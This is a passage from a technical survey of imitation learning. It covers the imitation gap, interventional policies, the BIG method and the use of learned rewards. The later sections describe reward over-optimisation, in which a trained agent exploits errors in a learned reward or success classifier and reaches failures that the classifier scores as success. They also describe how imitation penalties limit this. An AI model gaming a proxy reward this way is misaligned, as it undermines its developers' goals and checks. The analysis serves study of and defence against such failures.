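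Suppose a robot has to put K parcels on the correct shelf, left or right, and a printed list gives the shelf for each parcel. The two shelves are equally likely every time. The teacher already knows the list, so it starts on the parcels at once. Under the teacher-weighted cross-entropy, a student that has not read the list loses ln 2 at each parcel, and one that has read it loses nothing. If the student reads the list with probability q, it also loses −ln(1−q) at the start, because the teacher never does this. The expected total is

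−ln(1−q) + (1−q)·K ln 2,

which is lowest at

q = 1 − 1/(K ln 2)

if this is positive, and at zero otherwise. The best probability of reading the list is about 0.86 for ten parcels, 0.28 for two and zero for one.

A student that minimises its disagreement with the teacher at each state separately learns the average of the teacher's actions. Shenfeld and colleagues state this result for a student that minimises its total disagreement, but the parcel example is a counterexample. There, the student that minimises total disagreement reads the list, which the average of the teacher's actions never includes.

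The incentive depends on how much disagreement the student expects, not on how harmful a mistake would be or how long it takes to gather information. The robot never reads the list when it has one parcel, even if the wrong shelf would start a fire, but it usually does when it has ten, even if the shelves are interchangeable and reading takes all day. Tiger-Treasure has a single uncertain choice, so this penalty alone never leads the student to listen.

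#### Choosing the settings

Even when the loss omits the reward, researchers may still use it to choose settings. Weihs and colleagues compared settings, including β, by the trained students' reward on validation episodes. Nguyen and colleagues chose D̄ by a grid search and reported the best results. A developer without a reward could instead ask people to judge the finished students. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 70% one takes roughly 300 judged episodes per student. These judgements are still a form of reward, but collecting them is much less work than judging every training episode.

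### Hidden facts that ordinary behaviour reveals

Imitation without a reward works much better when the student's ordinary actions reveal the information it needs. The main danger in that case is latching, in which a student with memory treats its own past actions as if the teacher had taken them.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this mistake *self-delusion*. Their remedy is to treat the student's actions as *interventions*, which means that the choice of action provides no evidence about the hidden fact c. Only the results count:

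p(c|h) ∝ p(c) Πᵢ p(oᵢ|aᵢ, c).

This is the earlier formula for the lever game without the factor μ(aᵢ|c). The student then follows the *interventional policy*,

π(a|h) = Σ_c p(c|h) μ(a|s, c).

It samples a value for the hidden fact from its current belief and acts as the teacher would if that value were correct. This is a form of Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems.

Ortega and colleagues compared the two ways of updating in a game with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the teacher pulls the best one 60% of the time. The paper shows three runs of 20 pulls for each method. The student that counted its own actions as evidence settled on a wrong lever in two of its three runs, while the interventional student found the best lever in all three.

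A short calculation shows when a cloned student can recover. In Swamy and colleagues' version of the game, let e be the teacher's error rate, f the share of false signals and n the number of levers. When the student keeps pulling the same wrong lever, the log-odds in that lever's favour change at each pull by an average of

ln[ (1−e)(n−1)/e ] − (1−2f)·ln[ (1−f)/f ].

The expression before the minus sign is the false evidence from the student's own pull, and the rest is the true evidence from the signal. The student keeps pulling the lever if the total is positive and eventually stops if it is negative. This fits the sharp boundaries Swamy and colleagues found, where a slight change in either error rate decided whether a cloned student ever matched the teacher. With five levers and a teacher that is right 99% of the time, the signal would have to be right about 99.75% of the time for the student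 to stop.

Language models can form delusions in the same way, because their own output becomes part of the history. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model's own words should not count as evidence of what a user knows or intends. In the customer-service example, a model that has made up an order number may then treat it as the customer's.

#### Learning the interventional policy

If the teacher can answer queries, the student can learn this policy by acting for itself and asking what the teacher would have done. Ortega and colleagues call this *counterfactual teaching* and note its similarity to DAgger. They leave open the problem of learning from recordings alone. A large collection of recordings does not solve it, because a recording does not show what would happen after the student takes a different action.

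Swamy and colleagues proved how well such methods do in very long episodes. For DAgger-like methods, the student's average reward per step falls short of the teacher's by at most

H·ε,

where ε is the mismatch that remains late in the episode and H limits the cost of recovering from one mistake. A similar bound, without the factor H, covers methods that match the teacher's behaviour by practising in the environment. Neither kind of method uses the true reward. For behavioural cloning, the bound adds up the errors from every step, and in some tasks the early ones do permanent damage.

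The guarantee is strongest when the hidden fact stays the same throughout an episode, the history eventually reveals it, and the student can recover from early mistakes. What happens at the beginning doesn't affect an average over an endless episode, so the guarantee doesn't help in Tiger-Treasure, where the episode ends when the student opens the first door.

Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, avoid querying the teacher. Their method repeats three steps.

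1. The student acts in the environment, without receiving a reward.
2. An inference network learns to summarise the hidden fact from these episodes, by helping a second network to predict what happens next.
3. The inference network estimates the hidden fact in each of the teacher's recordings, and the student learns to copy the teacher's action given that estimate.

The student does not know the hidden fact when it collects the data, so its actions provide no evidence about that fact. The inference network therefore learns to estimate the fact only from the results of actions. When deployed, the student updates this estimate as it acts and does what the teacher would do given that estimate.

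The three tests used a moon landing in which the controls for two engines were sometimes swapped, a running robot with a hidden target speed, and a four-legged robot with a hidden destination. A cloned student with memory did much worse than one that was told the hidden fact. The new method matched DAgger in two tasks and came close in the third. DAgger probably did better there because its extra labels taught the student how to recover when it set off in the wrong direction.

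They also proved that recordings alone can be enough, which partly answers Ortega and colleagues' open question. The proof requires infinitely many recordings of infinite length, in each of which the teacher takes every action in every state infinitely often. One could then separate the environment's behavior in each recording from the teacher's. But a teacher who takes every action must sometimes turn on the lights or listen for the tiger, so the assumption rules out the hardest cases of the imitation gap, in which the teacher never does either.

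#### Where this stops working

An interventional student doesn't look for information on purpose. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues note that their policy may not identify the hidden fact as quickly as possible, and they leave active exploration out of their work. In Tiger-Treasure, the student guesses where the gold is and opens that door, as the teacher would. It earns −45 on average.

In the corridor, the result depends on how long the student keeps a guess. A student that guesses again at every step wanders like the ideal imitator and takes 13 steps on average, while one that keeps its guess until it sees an empty end takes 7, the best any student can do. This improvement requires no reward, but the student finds out where the goal is only because it comes across that information on the way there.

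### The Bayesian solution to the imitation gap

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio et al.) addresses the harder case, in which the student has to do something the teacher never does. One example is a robot that learns to pick fruit from human demonstrations. A person can feel whether a fruit is ripe, but the robot has no sense of touch, so when it is unsure it should turn the fruit and look at it from all sides. The demonstrations do not show this inspection or how much time is worth spending on it.

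The BIG method infers as much of the reward as it can from the demonstrations, and the developer supplies an estimate of the cost of exploring. It also needs a simulator, which does not have to provide rewards. The hidden fact may change what an action does, but the reward for a given state and action must be the same in every episode.

#### Inferring a reward

BIG assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features,

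r(s,a) = ω·ν(s,a),

where ν(s,a) is a list of numbers describing the state and action, and ω is an unknown list of weights. In Tiger-Treasure, the features simply indicate the current state, so ω contains one reward for each state.

The method starts with a bell-shaped prior over ω and updates it by Bayes' rule, using the exp(Q/τ) model of a teacher that sometimes makes mistakes. The update also accounts for which hidden fact the teacher probably knew in each demonstration. The resulting *posterior* is a distribution over the rewards that could explain what the teacher did. BIG approximates it with a bell curve centred on the most probable ω.

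This requires a Q-value for each ω under consideration. To avoid learning each one from scratch, BIG learns *successor features*, ψ(s,a), which are the expected discounted totals of the features starting from action a in state s. Then Q = ω·ψ, so trying a different ω takes only a dot product.

The demonstrations show which outcomes the teacher prefers, but the inferred size of the preference depends heavily on the developer's choice of τ. If τ is small, the model teacher nearly always picks the best action, so even a tiny difference in reward can explain perfect behaviour, whereas if τ is large, only a large difference can explain it.

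#### The cost of exploring

BIG therefore rescales the inferred rewards to a range the developer chooses. For Tiger-Treasure, Vuorio and colleagues chose −100 to 10. They call these bounds arbitrary but say the values reflect how undesirable failure is.

The developer also lists the states and actions in which exploring is allowed and gives each of them a reward of k·r_max, where r_max is the top of the range and k can take any value from r_min/r_max to 1. The developer can express uncertainty with a probability distribution over k, but only its mean affects the student, because the student maximises expected reward and never receives a reward that would help it narrow k down.

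Finally, the student trains by reinforcement learning in the simulator, using the completed reward. The aim is a *Bayes-optimal* policy, which earns the highest expected reward given the student's initial beliefs and what it can learn along the way. Such a policy explores when the information is worth more than the assumed penalty.

The table shows how k affects the best policy in Tiger-Treasure when listening is right 85% of the time. There is no discounting, and the rewards are 10 for the gold and −100 for the tiger, so the assumed penalty for listening is −10k. The last column gives the return if the true penalty is 1.

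| k | Assumed penalty | Average number of listens | Chance of finding the gold | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 40 | 0 | 50% | −45 |
| −1 | 10 | 1 | 85% | −7.5 |
| −0.5 | 5 | 2.7 | 97% | 4.0 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 4.2 | 99.5% | 5.2 |
| −0.02 | 0.2 | 5.7 | 99.9% | 4.2 |

A rough estimate of the penalty is good enough here. Any value between about 0.06 and 7.8 gives a return within 1.2 of the best possible, whereas guessing loses about 50.

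#### Three experiments

In Tiger-Treasure, Vuorio and colleagues tried a range of priors for k, with ten runs of each. As the mean of k rose, the student listened more and found the gold more often, but when the mean reached 1, the student never opened a door. In the simplified version above, where nothing more happens after a door opens, the student would never open a door if listening earned any positive reward. The effect of k therefore depends on the rewards that BIG infers for the other states. With the reward inferred from demonstrations alone, the student did not learn to explore properly.

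The next experiment tested whether BIG needs to infer what the teacher knew. The teacher walks in a loop to collect a reward of 2. In one context it can take a penalty-free route, and in the other it has to take a route with a penalty of 1. One of the contexts occurred in 90% of episodes. When the researchers ignored the context, the inferred reward did not distinguish between the two routes, and the student failed to use the penalty-free one even when it was open. When they inferred the context, the student did as well as one trained on the true reward. This experiment did not use a prior on k.

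The last experiment used a maze with two doors, in which the student could listen from any cell. After opening a door, it returned to the maze for another round. With k = 0.01, it performed about as well as a student trained on a reward that the researchers had written by hand. Without the prior, it chose its first door at random. A middle range of k values worked well, but values outside that range led to too much or too little listening. The researchers measured these results with their handwritten reward, which a developer who needed BIG would not have.

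#### How much of the reward the developer supplies

In Tiger-Treasure, the developer supplies nearly everything that determines whether the student listens. The developer sets the penalty for listening through k, and the difference in value between the two rooms through the chosen range. If the second room held 9 in gold and the developer kept the range of −100 to 10, the student would still listen about four times and earn about 5.8, whereas guessing would earn 9.5.

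The prior is the small part of the reward that demonstrations cannot provide, and its share is much smaller in larger tasks. A fruit grower can estimate what a few seconds of the robot's time are worth compared with an unripe fruit, while the demonstrations show what to pick and how. BIG reduces the problem from writing a complete reward to estimating a few numbers.

The other assumptions may be harder to satisfy. The developer has to know in advance where exploring is useful and safe. Vuorio and colleagues knew this from the design of their tasks, and for larger tasks they suggest looking at safe behaviour by non-experts. The reward has to be linear in features the developer already has, although those features could come from earlier training. In the experiments, the student also updated its beliefs with the exact probabilities instead of a learned approximation, which the researchers list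 among the things that would have to change before the method could handle larger problems.

### Putting a learned reward into the mixture

Another option is to learn a reward r̂ from data and use it in the mixture as if it were the true one. The kind of error this introduces depends on the data.

A reward learned from demonstrations provides little information about actions that nobody demonstrated. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), for example, trains a second network to tell the student's behaviour from the teacher's, and rewards the student for being mistaken for the teacher. A student that listens for the tiger is easy to tell apart from the teacher, so it gets a low reward. The imitation loss already discourages listening, and adding this reward discourages it further, whatever weight the reward is given.

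GAIL can be hard to use even when no new exploration is needed. In tests by Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, it did better than cloning in the moon landing but worse with both robots, even though it received four times as much data per training step as the other methods. In the lever game, it failed to reproduce a teacher that acts partly at random, because a student can always maximise GAIL's reward with a deterministic policy.

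People can also compare pairs of episodes. A common model gives the probability that they prefer episode 1 as

1 / ( 1 + exp( r̂₂ − r̂₁ ) ),

where r̂₁ and r̂₂ are the learned rewards of the two episodes. Unlike demonstrations, these comparisons can cover anything the student does. But they give a poor idea of how bad a disaster is if everyone agrees that it is one. If people prefer the gold to the tiger in all of 1,000 comparisons, a difference of 10 in reward fits the data almost as well as a difference of 110. With perfect listening, the student should pay up to 5 to listen in one case and up to 55 in the other. It would be more informative to ask which strategy people prefer, always listening or always guessing.

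A success classifier is simpler still. It looks at the final situation and gives 1 for apparent success and 0 for failure. It ignores how the student got there, and it sometimes mistakes failure for success. Suppose it wrongly accepts one failed situation in 1,000. It will look very accurate on test data, but if a student can reach 5,000 different failed situations, there is a 99% chance that the classifier accepts at least one of them. Reinforcement learning will tend to find such a situation, because it gets the same reward as real success. The learned reward then keeps rising while the true reward falls, which is called *over-optimisation*.

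#### How imitation limits the damage

The imitation term makes errors harder to exploit if they lie far from what the teacher does. Suppose the student sees everything the teacher sees and pays a penalty of α·KL(π‖μ). Its best policy is then

π(a) ∝ μ(a)·exp( r̂(a)/α ).

Suppose the teacher takes its usual action 99.9% of the time and another action 0.1% of the time, and the learned reward is 1 for the usual action but mistakenly 2 for the other. The student takes the overrated action 0.7% of the time when the penalty weight α is 0.5, 13% when α is 0.2, and 96% when α is 0.1. A modest reduction in the penalty can therefore remove most of its protection against errors in the learned reward.

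If the true and learned rewards for a whole episode both lie between 0 and 1, and the penalty covers the whole episode, the student's expected true reward is also guaranteed to be at most 1/(4α) below the teacher's. The bound holds because multiplying the teacher's probabilities by exp(r̂/α) and renormalizing can move at most that much probability from good outcomes to bad ones. The student therefore loses at most a quarter of the maximum reward when α is 1, but when α is 0.1 the bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 1.

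The same formula applies if the learned reward is right and the rare action really is worth 2. The teacher rarely or never presses the button in Tiger Door or fools a classifier, so the penalty discourages both equally. A penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation may also prevent the information gathering that the reward was supposed to teach.

#### Adaptive weights and learned rewards

Some rules for setting the imitation weight that are safe with the true reward become risky with a learned reward r̂. TGRL lowers the teacher's influence when the policy trained on reward alone scores higher than the student. If that policy scores higher by exploiting an error in r̂, TGRL will reduce the teacher's influence when the student needs it to avoid the same error. Annealing the imitation weight to zero, which worked well in kickstarting, has a similar risk because the student ends up training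 on the learned reward alone.

COSIL's target for disagreement with the teacher doesn't depend on the reward, which was a weakness when copying the teacher was dangerous but is useful when r̂ is wrong. Suppose a task has a single decision, and r̂ overrates an action that the teacher never takes. Under the teacher-weighted cross-entropy with α fixed at 0.1, the student takes this action 90% of the time if the error makes it look better than the teacher's action by 1, and 99% of the time if it looks better by 10. With a target disagreement of 0.1, COSIL would keep the student to taking it about 10% of the time in both cases. The protection is weaker in a longer task because the target is an average over all steps, so a student that copies the teacher perfectly at 99 steps could use all the allowed disagreement at the remaining one.

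ADVISOR falls in between, because it relies on the learned reward only in states where the teacher is unpredictable. Those are often states in which hidden information matters, and a reward learned from demonstrations is least reliable there.

None of these rules can distinguish a useful departure from an exploited error, so someone has to look at what the student did. A developer can have people judge a sample of the student's new episodes, add those judgements to the data for r̂ and continue training. The episodes that depart furthest from the teacher are the best to check, because errors and discoveries are both most likely there.
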